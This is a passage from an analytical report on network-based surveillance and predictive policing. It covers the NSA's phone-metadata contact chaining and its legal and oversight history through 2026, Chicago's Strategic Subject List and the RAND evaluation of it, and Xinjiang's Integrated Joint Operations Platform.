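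Real totals are lower when friends have friends in common, but numbers that many people call raise them, often by much more. Suppose Ben is the seed and he calls a voicemail number that ten million other customers also use. The voicemail service is one hop from Ben, and all ten million customers are two hops away. The third hop adds everyone any of them has called. Helplines and pizza restaurants have the same effect on a smaller scale. NSA technicians could remove busy numbers like these only after recognising them.

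The NSA used about 300 seeds in 2012. PCLOB calculated that if each person had 75 contacts, a single seed would bring in over 420,000 numbers, and 300 seeds would put more than 120 million into the corporate store. This estimate doesn't account for overlap between seeds, many of which presumably belonged to people who knew each other.

The FBI reviewed a sample of the tips that the NSA sent it between 2001 and 2004, when the collection ran on presidential authority alone. Most of the tips came from phone metadata. According to an inspectors general's report that the government declassified in 2015, 1.2% of the sampled tips contributed significantly to identifying a terrorist, deporting a suspect or recruiting an informant. This is one of the field's few precision figures from real use. About 99 tips in 100 led to nothing important, but each still gave an FBI agent a reason to look into somebody's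 life.

### What researchers learned from volunteers' phones

Officials defending the programme often stressed that nobody was listening to the calls. In *Evaluating the Privacy Properties of Telephone Metadata* (2016), Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell of Stanford University tested how much privacy this gave callers. They used an Android app to collect logs of about 250,000 calls and 1.2 million text messages from 823 volunteers.

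The team estimated that an analyst with one seed, two hops and 18 months of records could reach about 25,000 people. That corresponds to roughly 160 contacts per person, towards the upper end of the table. The older rules, which allowed three hops and five years of records, put a large part of the US population within reach, partly because many people call the same numbers. In an early analysis in December 2013, Mayer and Mutchler found that 17.5% of participants had called the same T-Mobile voicemail number, which put those participants within two hops of each other.

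Although the records lacked names, the team identified the owners of 82% of a sample of numbers by combining automated lookups, web searches and a cheap commercial database.

The researchers also tried to guess sensitive facts from the pattern of calls. One participant had a long call with a cardiology practice, short ones with a medical laboratory and a pharmacy, and calls to a hotline for a heart-monitoring device, so the team inferred an irregular heartbeat. A second participant called a dealer in AR-type rifles and then the helpline of a company that makes them, so the team inferred that the participant owned one. Public sources confirmed both inferences. A third called a hardware store, a locksmith, a hydroponics supplier and a shop selling cannabis pipes within three weeks. A fourth had a long early-morning call with her sister, then called Planned Parenthood several times over the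 following weeks.

Out of tact, the researchers did not ask the last two whether they had grown cannabis or had an abortion. These are striking cases from a group of volunteers, so they don't show how often such guesses are right. A guess can harm someone either way, because it could expose an abortion if it is right or send the police to someone who grows tomatoes indoors if it is wrong.

### What the records contributed to investigations

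The intelligence agencies had a serious case for the programme. Phone companies keep records for different periods and in different formats, but a single database let an analyst trace a suspect's contacts across all the companies within minutes, going back up to five years. An empty result was also useful, because it could show that a foreign plot had no American branch. The surveillance court had renewed the programme more than 30 times.

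Officials often cited Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the 11 September hijackers, to justify collecting domestic phone records. In 2000 he phoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The NSA was monitoring the house but did not realise that the caller was in the United States. A search of domestic records for the Yemeni number would have shown that he was. PCLOB answered that the government already knew the number and could have asked the phone companies about it without collecting everyone's call records. It also blamed the failure to find him on agencies not sharing what they knew.

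In 2013 officials said that NSA surveillance had helped in 54 terrorism cases. Only 12 of these involved the domestic phone records. PCLOB, which had access to classified files, examined all 12. The government has discussed four of them publicly.

| Suspect | What the phone records added |
|---|---|
| Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway in 2009 | A new number for an accomplice whom the FBI already knew |
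| David Headley, who helped to plan an attack on a Danish newspaper | Contacts that largely duplicated what the FBI had found |
| Khalid Ouazzani, who sent money to al-Qaeda from Kansas City | Checks on his contacts, after other surveillance had identified him |
| Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab | An indirect link to a number in Somalia, which led the FBI to investigate him again |

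PCLOB concluded that the programme had not made "a concrete difference" in any investigation of a threat to the United States. In seven years it had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, Moalin, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. It mainly provided extra leads on known suspects, which mostly repeated the FBI's own work, and reassurance that foreign plots had no American link. A presidential review group had also found in December 2013 that the programme "was not essential to preventing attacks", as the Cato Institute later told Congress.

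The board voted three to two to recommend ending the programme. According to PCLOB's later account, the two dissenters, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, did not want the programme to stop before an adequate alternative existed. Both also rejected the majority's view that it was illegal. Brand argued that a tool's past record is a poor guide to its value in a future crisis, and Cook thought the majority had defined success too narrowly.

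Brand's argument is reasonable, because large attacks are rare and seven years is a short time. But it would justify keeping almost any database indefinitely, since no number of failures could count against keeping it. The majority weighed this possible benefit against the harm to everyone else. PCLOB expected people with lawful reasons for confidentiality, such as journalists' sources and members of advocacy groups, to make fewer calls or go to some trouble to hide them. It had seen no sign that the NSA was using the records to harass or blackmail anyone, but considered the risk real given the government's conduct in the twentieth century.

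### From bulk collection to two hops

PCLOB's majority found four legal faults in the program. The records had no connection to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them. Treating every American's calls as "relevant" made the word meaningless. The companies had to supply new records each day, though the statute covered only records they already held. The statute also let the FBI, not the NSA, collect records.

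In May 2015, a federal appeals court in New York also held, in *ACLU v. Clapper*, that Section 215 did not authorise bulk collection. The court therefore did not need to decide whether the Constitution allowed it.

Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act the following month. Bulk collection under Section 215 ended that November, and the records stayed with the phone companies. To get them, the government had to persuade the surveillance court that it had reasonable suspicion about a specific number or other identifier. The companies then supplied records within two hops of it. President Obama had already cut the limit from three hops to two in January 2014, six days before PCLOB published a recommendation to do the same.

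Two hops still brought in a very large number of people. According to PCLOB's 2020 review of the new programme, the NSA received 151 million call records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018. The 2018 records included more than 19 million different phone numbers. The intelligence agencies reported 11 targets for that year, or about 1.7 million numbers per target. Ordinary contacts could account for that many in two hops only if each person had about 1,300 of them. Some targets presumably had several phones, but the records also included marketing companies' numbers, so much of the total probably came from businesses that call thousands of strangers.

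The benefits were small. The programme cost over $100 million in three years, according to PCLOB, and led to 15 intelligence reports, or nearly $7 million per report. PCLOB found that only two contained information the FBI didn't already have. Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*, writes that after one report the FBI vetted a person and took no further action, and that after the other, which concerned a phone number already known to the authorities, it opened a foreign intelligence investigation.

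In the programme's defence, PCLOB noted that metadata can't be expected to produce as many reports as message content, and that technology had changed since the original programme. By then many people used messaging apps that leave no ordinary call record. Even so, the programme produced two new leads in three years, which suggests the majority's low estimate of the old programme's value was about right.

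The phone companies also sent the NSA records it had no right to receive. In 2018 the agency announced it was deleting everything it had collected under the new law, because it could not separate the lawful records from the rest. The errors recurred, and the NSA suspended the programme in early 2019. Section 215 lapsed on 15 March 2020, when the House and the Senate failed to agree on a renewal. The FBI kept an older power to obtain records from a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental firms, and could still use Section 215 for investigations that had already begun.

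Cryptographers have since designed ways to follow links between phone numbers without revealing everyone else's records.

### Does the Constitution protect call records?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and usually requires police to get a warrant before a search. The government argued that bulk collection was not a search, relying on *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). Baltimore police suspected Michael Smith of robbing a woman and then phoning her with threats, so they had the phone company record the numbers he dialled from home. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because Smith had voluntarily given the numbers to the company. Lawyers call this principle the third-party doctrine.

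Collecting records of a whole country's calls over five years goes far beyond collecting one robbery suspect's numbers. The doctrine still allows it if applied strictly, because it does not treat taking a person's numbers as a search, however many people are included.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to extend the doctrine to phone location records. The FBI had obtained 127 days of records showing which masts a robbery suspect's phone had used. The Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining them was a search and generally required a warrant. It reasoned that people can hardly live without a phone and do not really choose to share their movements with the phone company. The majority left *Smith* in place.

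Moalin, the taxi driver in PCLOB's table, challenged bulk collection in an appeals court after a jury convicted him and three other men in 2013. Electrospaces reports that in September 2020 the court held in *United States v. Moalin* that the programme had violated the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and suggested that it may also have been unconstitutional. The judges added that officials' public statements about the programme's part in the case did not match the classified record. They still upheld the convictions because they found that the phone records had not tainted the evidence at trial.

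Electrospaces objects that the judges confused contact chaining with data mining, which is far more extensive. A chain from one suspect shows an analyst much less than a search for patterns across the whole country. But this difference is a weaker defence of the collection itself, because the NSA took everyone's records in either case, and the corporate store allowed other kinds of analysis.

The most recent ruling, the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), concerns a search that starts from a place instead of a person. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, the police obtained a "geofence" warrant ordering Google to produce location data for every phone within 150 metres of the building. Google first gave the police anonymised data for one hour. The police narrowed the list, and Google supplied two hours of movements for the remaining phones. After the police narrowed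 the list again, Google handed over identifying details for three users, including Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that obtaining Chatrie's data was a search. Google's records located a phone to within about 20 metres, roughly every two minutes. The Court rejected the government's arguments that two hours of data were too little to count as a search and that Chatrie had chosen to share them with Google. It noted that Google had repeatedly prompted users to turn the feature on, often warning that their devices would not work correctly without it.

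*Supreme Court restricts use of geofence warrants* (Totenberg and Martin, 2026), an NPR report, says the Court ruled six to three and that Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the majority opinion, said the technique violates the Fourth Amendment. According to the Court's own summary, the holding was narrower, that a search took place. A search can be lawful with a valid warrant. *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail* (Macdonald, 2026) also notes that the ruling doesn't ban police access to location histories.

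In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court repeated *Carpenter*'s distinction between location data and "telephone numbers and bank records", so *Smith* still applies to the numbers a person dials. But the Court also wrote that protection does not depend on how much the government takes, especially when officials can pick what they want from "an all-encompassing database". A lawyer challenging a new bulk phone programme would quote that passage. The Court has never ruled on such a programme, and for now the strongest legal barrier is that Congress has not authorised one.

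### What the oversight board can still do in 2026

PCLOB has often been too weak to act. All its seats were empty from January 2008 to August 2012, while the phone programme was running, and its first full-time chairman took office a week before Snowden's first disclosure. The inspection that exposed the programme's poor results came after a leak and requests from Congress and the president.

In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's Democratic members, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May Judge Reggie Walton, who had reprimanded the NSA over its alert list in 2009, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful. In July the D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended his order while it considered the case (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). It then put the appeal on hold until the Supreme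 Court had decided a similar dispute about the Federal Trade Commission, according to Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues (2025).

In that decision, issued the same day as *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court ruled that presidents have unlimited authority to dismiss members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*. The ruling makes the two men's case much harder to win, but their appeal was still open in November 2026. *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the appeals court to side with them. A few days later, the court's judges considered removals at two little-known boards, presumably including this one, according to *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026).

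The board needs three members for a quorum. Without one, it cannot open or close projects, The Record reported, though its staff can continue work that members approved earlier. Williams confirmed that no new project can officially begin until two more members join her, according to Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*. She said the staff had also produced recommendations when the board lacked a quorum in 2021 and 2022.

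In April 2026 the staff of the single-member surveillance watchdog published a report on Section 702, the law under which the NSA and FBI collect foreigners' communications, including those with Americans, without a warrant. The report praised the law's value and warned that too few FBI searches for Americans' data could leave threats undetected. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who called it "a BethCLOB report". The FBI has admitted to improperly searching this data for people arrested during the racial justice protests of 2020 and people involved in the Capitol riot of January 2021. An oversight body that encourages more searches therefore has to deal convincingly with the risk that the data will be used for other purposes.

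The board replied that its members had adopted the rules for such reports in October 2024, when it still had a quorum. A later staff report found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats "lacks rigor and clarity", according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*. The staff can evidently still read classified files and publish unwelcome findings about methods. But the board no longer offers the open disagreement of 2014, when three members told the president to end a programme, two explained why they would keep it, and readers could compare the arguments.

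Even a victory in court would not restore the quorum. Felten's term, including the extra year that the law allowed him, ended in January 2026, so only LeBlanc could return, and he and Williams would be one member short. The board can start a new investigation only if the president nominates more members and the Senate confirms them. Under the Supreme Court's ruling, the president could probably dismiss those members if he disliked their findings.

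## Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In 2012 the Chicago Police Department began ranking people by how likely they were to get shot or to shoot someone, so that police and social workers could step in first. The ranking was called the Strategic Subject List, or the "heat list". To produce it, the department followed links from murder victims through its records of people arrested together, much as the NSA had followed links from suspected terrorists. Federal grants of $3.8 million paid for researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology (IIT) to build six versions of the software. The department ended the programme in November 2019.

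### Gun violence in co-arrest networks

A co-arrest network links people whom police arrested for the same incident, giving a rough map of who commits crimes with whom. The sociologist Andrew Papachristos had found that homicide victims tended to have links to other victims in such networks, and his work inspired the department's first model.

His later studies strengthened the case. In *Tragic, but not random* (2015), he and his colleagues used six years of Chicago data to show that 70% of people with nonfatal gunshot wounds belonged to co-arrest networks containing less than 6% of the city's population. People with more gunshot victims around them in the network had higher odds of becoming victims themselves.

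*Modeling Contagion Through Social Networks to Explain and Predict Gunshot Violence* (2017), by Ben Green, Thibaut Horel and Papachristos, treats shootings as a contagion. Its network included 138,163 people, of whom 9,773 had suffered gun violence. According to the model, 63% of 11,123 shootings spread through social ties. On average, a victim was shot 125 days after the person most responsible for exposing him was shot. In Chicago magazine's *How Violence Cascades Through Chicago*, Papachristos said this leaves three to four months in which the people around a victim are at severe risk, which would give outreach workers time to reach them.

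The concentration of shootings is well established, but the forecasting claim is weaker. *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022) points out that the 2017 model used some co-arrests that happened only after an outreach worker would have had to act. The model's makers also tested it on the data they had fitted it to. Green stressed a different limit, telling *Communications of the ACM* that the team had studied "who was getting shot", not who was shooting, and that this was more a matter for public health.

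### From 426 names to nearly 400,000 scores

*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes in detail the only two inputs to the first version of the list, which were a person's first-degree and second-degree links to homicide victims through joint arrests. If police once arrested Ana with Ben, who was later murdered, Ana has a first-degree link to a homicide victim. If police also arrested Ana with Chloe, Chloe has a second-degree link to Ben, whom she may never have met.

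The model counted both kinds of link over five years and gave recent ones more weight. Each extra link raised the estimated risk by more than the one before. For people with many links, the estimated risk of being murdered was thousands of times the general public's. Saunders and colleagues thought such figures reflected the shape of the fitted curve more than real danger, and the designers capped the score at "500+".

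The department planned to list the 20 highest scorers in each of its 22 districts, plus everyone at the cap. Its operations centre then added and removed names using its own intelligence. The list that went to district commanders on 26 March 2013 had 426 names. The average person on it was 22 years old and had 19 arrests on record, one first-degree link and seven second-degree links. About 96% were men and 77% were Black.

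By August 2016 the department was using Version 5, which no longer used links between associates. The Chicago Police Department's *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016) explains that IIT had found that a person's own recent record was a much better guide than his associates' records. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020) lists the inputs of the last two versions.

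| Version | Inputs | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (list issued March 2013) | First- and second-degree co-arrest links to homicide victims | 426 on the list |
| 5 (in use by August 2016) | Times shot; times a victim of serious assault; age at latest arrest; trend in crime incidents; arrests for weapons, violence and drugs; gang affiliation | 399,412 with a score |
| 6 (January 2019) | As Version 5, without drug arrests and gang affiliation | 313,513 with a risk tier |

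Part of this growth came from the department sharing more of the scores. In 2013, IIT had also scored people outside the 426, but commanders received only the list. Later, everyone arrested in the previous four years, even for a traffic misdemeanour, had a score that any officer could look up. A gunshot victim who had never been arrested had no score, because the department gave identification numbers only to people it had arrested.

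The last version also used the graph again. John Hollywood, one of the three RAND evaluators, explained in *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2024) that the software adjusted the scores so that people with many co-arrest links to each other had similar ones. Ana's score could therefore depend on her associates again, even though links were not among the six official inputs.

The department said that no version used race, sex, home neighbourhood or "which gang he or she is a member of". The inspector general lists gang affiliation as an input to Version 5. Both statements can be true if the software recorded whether people belonged to a gang but not which one.

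### The RAND evaluation

Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation RAND followed the 426 people for a year. The department would not choose at random who went on the list, so the team built a comparison group from people left off it. This was possible because selection had not strictly followed the scores. Some districts had few people with very high scores and listed lower scorers, while the operations centre left some high scorers off.

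The team started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim. For each of them it estimated $p$, the probability that someone of that age, arrest history, network position and score would be on the list. It then gave each person the weight

$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A person with a $p$ of 0.5 has a weight of 1, and a person with a $p$ of 0.01 has a weight of about 0.01. After weighting, the comparison group closely resembled the listed people in age, sex, race and arrests, and carried about as much information as 273 equally weighted people. The listed people still had a higher average score, 269 against 209, and the team adjusted for this difference in its final estimates.

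| Outcome within a year | Odds for listed people, relative to the comparison group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.37 to 1.75 |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | 0.28 to 3.85 |
| Arrest for murder | 1.57 | 0.64 to 3.89 |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.24 to 6.71 |

(The intervals follow from the standard errors in the paper.)

Saunders and colleagues found no evidence that the list protected anyone. After it was introduced, homicides in the city fell by about four a month, but the team found a larger fall when it tested start dates in each of the six previous months. Only three of the year's 405 homicide victims were on the list. They made up 0.7% of the people listed, a rate nearly 50 times that of the city as a whole but only about twice that of other arrestees with links to a victim.

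The one clear difference between the groups was in arrests for shootings. Police arrested nine listed people for a shooting and five people in the comparison group. Listed people were also about 50% more likely to appear on a contact card, the form on which officers record an encounter, but these extra encounters did not explain the arrests. The way officers used the list may explain them, since the department told the researchers that officers went through it for possible suspects after a shooting.

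Saunders and colleagues also considered whether the list had provoked violence. They knew the date of the shooting for only five of the nine people arrested, which was too few to tell. They doubted that the list had this effect, because commanders who were frank about the programme's other problems never mentioned a surge in shootings by people on the list.

### The department's reply

The department responded within days of publication that RAND had studied the first few months of an early model, that Version 5 was "nothing like" it and more than three times as accurate, and that the study had not tested the predictions. The last point is correct, as Saunders and colleagues acknowledge. They also report that, by IIT's own figure, 29% of the top 400 people in a later version became involved in gun violence within 18 months.

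Later research supports the department's belief that police records can predict shootings. Heller and colleagues trained a model on older Chicago data and tested it on the 18 months from April 2018. Of the 500 people it ranked highest, 83 (16.6%) were shot, 106 times the citywide rate. A simple regression did nearly as well. Even so, about five in six of the top 500 were not shot, and at least 65% of people in the department's own highest risk tier would be neither shot nor arrested for a shooting in 18 months.

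But nobody outside the project tested the department's main claim, that the improved model made the programme work. According to the inspector general, neither the department nor RAND evaluated Versions 2 to 5. Hollywood recalls that when RAND was due to evaluate the last version, the department stopped work on it and had the team study its crime centres instead. Because the department replaced its software faster than anyone could evaluate it, it could always say that criticism was out of date.

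In an academic review of police research, CEBCP classes the 2016 study as rigorous and its result as "no evidence of effect", which is weaker than evidence of no effect. The interval for shooting victims runs from a reduction of nearly two-thirds to an increase of three-quarters, so the study could easily have missed a useful benefit.

Weighting can only balance factors that appear in the records. The operations centre used its own intelligence to pick names, so it may have picked men whom detectives already suspected and who might have been arrested anyway. The arrest finding also rests on nine people and was the only significant result among five outcomes. A strict correction for testing five outcomes would leave it just short of the usual threshold for significance. The finding still deserves some credence because the department itself described officers using the list in this way. But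 the study counted arrests, not convictions, so it doesn't show that the nine were guilty.

The study also could not establish whether the idea itself was flawed or the programme was poorly run. RAND's researchers watched 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders account for crime in their districts, and nobody mentioned the list in more than two-thirds of the presentations. Hollywood, citing a reviewer, told ABC7 Chicago that a department should expect little from merely handing out a list of names.

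### How an offer of help produced a list of suspects

When describing the programme publicly, the department focused on "custom notifications", in which a police officer, a community member and a social worker would visit someone at high risk, warn him that he might be killed or imprisoned, and offer services. In the pilot year, only one district did anything like this, and fewer than 5% of the people on the list were in that district.

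The other commanders received 426 names labelled "persons of interest" and almost no instructions. The first model estimated each person's risk of being murdered, but the list didn't distinguish likely victims from likely offenders. A man who had never hurt anybody could rank high because two of his friends had been killed. Officers mostly stopped people and looked for suspects, because that was what they knew how to do. Seven districts sent officers to find the listed people, ten told officers to make contact if they noticed them, and the rest did some of both. At one meeting, senior officers suggested looking for ways to detain people on the list for longer, instead of arresting them for minor offences and releasing them within hours.

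The Chicago Police Department then made the repurposing official in its written orders. Its *Gang Violence Reduction Strategy* (2015) sets out criteria for selecting people for tougher prosecution, which include being on the Strategic Subject List and, separately, being the victim of a shooting. Being shot also raised a person's score on the list, so the same shooting could count against the victim twice.

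Christopher Mallette, who ran the city's violence reduction strategy, told The Verge that the aim was to show people "the carrot and the stick". The notification visit came with an offer of help, but under a police order, anyone who had received one could face harsher charges at his next arrest. An innocent man who accepted the visit and ignored the offer was therefore worse off than if nobody had flagged him.

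The department denied using the scores this way. In 2016 the police superintendent said the list was not for targeting people for arrest, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. A Chicago Police Department web page about the last version says that "under no circumstance" did the model enter into enforcement decisions. That may have been the intention for Version 6, but the inspector general found that in August 2019 the order on tougher prosecution still referred to the old list. The Daily Herald reported that police had used the scores to pick people for targeted busts.

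### Arrests as both input and result

When officers use a score to decide whom to stop, their stops can change the score. Suppose Ben and Chloe each carry an illegal gun one day in ten. In a year, officers search Ben 20 times because of his score, and Chloe twice. They would find a gun on Ben about twice, and would have about a one-in-five chance of finding one on Chloe. At the next update, Ben's weapons arrests raise his score and give officers a new reason to search him, even though he carried a gun no more often than Chloe.

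Arrests also affected how accurate the model appeared to be. Later versions predicted who would become a "party to violence", which in practice meant someone who was shot or arrested for a shooting. Heller and colleagues note that in the early 2010s police made an arrest in under half of Chicago's homicides and fewer than 10% of its nonfatal shootings. If detectives start with the high scorers, their arrests count as correct predictions, while an unlisted gunman whom nobody investigates doesn't count as a miss. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil made a similar complaint in her mathbabe post *Chicago’s “Heat List” predicts arrests, doesn’t protect people or deter crime* (2016), writing that police arrested people on their lists and then cited those arrests as proof that the lists were accurate.

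The argument for this feedback loop is stronger than the evidence that it occurred. RAND found more contact cards for listed people but no clear overall rise in their arrests. The 2013 list did not change during the evaluation, and the Version 5 scores did not change for almost two and a half years, so new arrests had few chances to affect either. For most people in the database, the more immediate problem was that their old scores remained in place.

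### The inspector general's review

The city's inspector general examined Versions 5 and 6 and called their scores unreliable. The police department had not updated the Version 5 scores between August 2016 and January 2019. People who went four years without an arrest kept their scores, although under the model's rules they should have dropped off the list. People first arrested after August 2016 had no score. Some records lacked the person's age at the latest arrest, which mattered because younger people scored higher. Others listed crimes committed after the person's death. These errors affected a small share of people.

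The score also ignored how a case ended. If police arrested Ana for carrying a gun and a court acquitted her, the arrest still counted. The inspector general recommended treating arrests with and without convictions differently, and warned that the tougher charges after a notification could in effect punish people for crimes nobody had proved. Counting arrests is defensible, since trials take months and a warning about a shooting may be needed in weeks. The inspector general accepted this argument and took no view on whether an arrest alone predicts violence. Updating the score after each acquittal would have fixed much of the problem.

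Few officers knew what the scores meant. The only training material for commanders covered Version 3 and described the score as dependent on co-arrests, which was no longer true. Two commanders knew of no formal training. One estimated that 95% of the people with a score were gang members or associates, and a district intelligence officer said that all of them were, but the department's data identified 16.3% as confirmed gang members. An officer who believed either claim would treat any score, however low, as a sign of gang membership, even that of a man whose only arrest was for a minor offence.

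The police department shared the scores with outside agencies, although senior police staff told the inspector general that no outside agency could see them. In July 2015 the department signed an agreement to give the scores to the county sheriff, who used them partly for a voluntary anti-violence programme in the jail. The department also sometimes sent prosecutors records containing defendants' scores. From January 2019, some of its emails to the mayor's office about the previous day's shootings mentioned whether the victim or the offender had a score. Officers had been writing scores into arrest reports since March 2015, so any agency with access to the reports could see them. Staff at the outside agencies said they had received no guidance on how to use the scores, and the police did not monitor how they used them.

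A prosecutor reading such a report could not tell whether a man's high score came from violence he had committed or from his having been shot. She might also count the score as evidence separate from his arrests, although the arrests were used to calculate it.

### The end of the programme

The department told the inspector general in August 2019 that it would shut the programme down, and did so on 1 November, a month after the federal grant ended. The department had no plan to fund the programme itself, and IIT had still not given it the algorithm. No court had ruled against the list, but press and civil liberties groups had criticised it for years. In 2017, a version that the *Chicago Sun-Times* had obtained after a long legal battle showed that the list included people never charged with a violent or gun crime. The ACLU of Illinois welcomed the closure and said the department should never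 have used the models.

The inspector general asked the department to delete the scores from its databases, remove them from its orders and stop other agencies from seeing them. Scores copied into arrest reports are presumably much harder to remove. Officers continued to make custom notifications but chose people by other means, and the harsher charging rule still applied to those they notified.

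Heller and colleagues propose using predictions to offer people social services instead of to direct police. A false positive would then lead to an unneeded offer of help rather than an extra police stop. Their model predicts only who will get shot, which police and hospitals record far more consistently than who did the shooting. They calculate that a service that halved the risk for the top 500 people would be worth up to $190,900 per person. The model's average predictions were accurate for Black, white and Hispanic people, though it could still rank individuals wrongly. A third of the city's shooting victims had too little contact with the police to receive a prediction. Because the records came from the Chicago police, the city would also have to ensure that the police never received the ranking.

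## Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

Chicago's police wanted to prevent shootings. The police in Xinjiang, in north-west China, run a far larger system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), to find people the state considers untrustworthy. About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in the region. The IJOP pools records about residents and flags some people for officials to investigate. The authorities sent many of those flagged between 2016 and 2018 to "political education" camps, which held an estimated one million people.

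The crackdown grew out of a "Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism" begun in 2014, and became much harsher after Chen Quanguo took over as the region's Communist Party secretary in August 2016. Human Rights Watch (2018) found that the regional police had posted procurement notices for the platform since that month. A subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor, supplied the platform. In March 2016 CETC had announced a government contract for software that would collate people's everyday behaviour and flag unusual activity to predict terrorism.

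### What the police app recorded

The most detailed evidence about the platform comes from a phone app on which officials receive its alerts and send back reports. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy in early 2018 and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineer it. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) describes the results. The researchers had no password and never connected to the police servers, so they could see which alerts the app could display and which questions officials had to answer, but not how the central system picked people.

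| Source of records | What could trigger an alert |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Leaving the area where one is registered to live, or using someone else's ID card |
| Phones | Going "off-grid", or using a number registered to another person |
| Electricity meters | Using an "unusual" amount of power |
| Petrol stations | Buying fuel for a car registered to someone else |
| Border records | Staying abroad "too long" |

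Officials supplied much of the rest of the platform's data. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 officials to visit people at home, and the app has fields for a person's height, blood type, car colour, bank account and religion. Officers also had to record whether someone used any of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks. When they questioned people in the street or in a camp, they chose from a list of 36 problematic "person types". The authorities regarded both unauthorised preaching of the Quran and "not socializing with neighbors, often avoiding using the front door" as suspicious.

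Most alerts appear to follow simple conditional rules. For example, if a car's driver is not its registered owner, an officer has to find out why. PRODIGAL used much more sophisticated statistics. A press analysis that the Central Tibetan Administration reposted also found no evidence that artificial intelligence makes the platform's decisions about individuals, although facial-recognition cameras supply some of its data.

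The rules were simple enough for officers to understand easily, but the police did not tell residents what they were. One man told Human Rights Watch that officers had plugged his phone into a device and searched it for five minutes. He said people did not know which apps or websites counted as unlawful, so they could not tell what to delete.

### How a relative's flag counted

The platform also flagged people for their relationships. One type of alert covers the "four associations", which are links to the clues in a case, to someone on the run, to someone abroad and to someone under special watch. Another covers "problematic" individuals. The source code lists 12 kinds, apart from "others", and all 12 are people related to someone who, for example, cannot be contacted, left the country three days ago or has opened a new phone account.

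One of the 12 categories covers anyone related to a person whom the platform monitors. Suppose the police start to monitor a man because his phone is in someone else's name. His sister then qualifies for investigation. If they decide to monitor her too, her husband qualifies, and if they monitor him, so does his brother. The NSA's phone programme stopped at three hops, but these categories set no limit. The app does not reveal how often the police went on to monitor the relatives they investigated, so it does not show how far the chains ran in practice.

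A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Nur said his family's ID cards had set off the machines at checkpoints ever since the police took him away. Officers explained that he and his family were blacklisted because he was a foreign national and had been detained.

### From a silent phone to a camp

A phone that goes off-grid is a good example of how an alert could end in detention:

1. The platform loses track of a phone and sends a local officer an "investigative mission" with the number.
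2. The officer questions the owner and picks a reason for the silence from a drop-down menu.
3. The officer reports back whether the person seems suspicious and whether the case needs further investigation.
4. Police and other officials decide whether to detain the person. Neither a prosecutor nor a court appears to take part, and the person has no right to a lawyer.

In an interview published by Human Rights Watch (2020), an official who worked with the platform described how officials handled its alerts. At first, if officials marked someone as suspicious, the village committee and the police took the person into custody. Later they rarely did so. They had too many alerts to check each one seriously, so when the system had lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had just been working in the fields, and if he said yes, they recorded that everything was fine. An alert about a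 silent phone could therefore lead to a camp or be dismissed, depending on the date and the official.

The official also described "quotas for arrests in all the locales", and said that in the early months the police arrested people who had spread terrorist videos, funded a militant group or taken part in riots. After the quotas were introduced, by this account, the police began to arrest drunkards, street fighters and people they thought lazy, and to accuse them of extremism. This is one person's testimony, but pressure to make arrests is plausible because the app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks and logged their location when they filed information. The campaign also targeted officials whom the authorities thought disloyal, so those who cleared too many neighbours put themselves at risk.

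### One week in June 2017

*China Cables*, an investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) into surveillance and mass internment in Xinjiang, is based on leaked secret papers. One of them, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), gives the outcome of the platform's flags in the four prefectures of southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017. That week the platform gave local governments the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons".

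| What officials did | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent them to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Were "temporarily unable" to detain them | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put them under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Detained them as criminal suspects | 706 | 3% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |

Officials sent 22 people to "education and training", the official term for the camps, for every one they detained as a criminal suspect. The phrase "temporarily unable" suggests that officials would have detained many of the others if they could have found them. Some prefecture figures do not add up in the English translation, but an error of a few hundred would barely change these shares. Multiplying the week's figures by 52 would not give a reliable annual total, because the list may include a backlog and the campaign was near its height.

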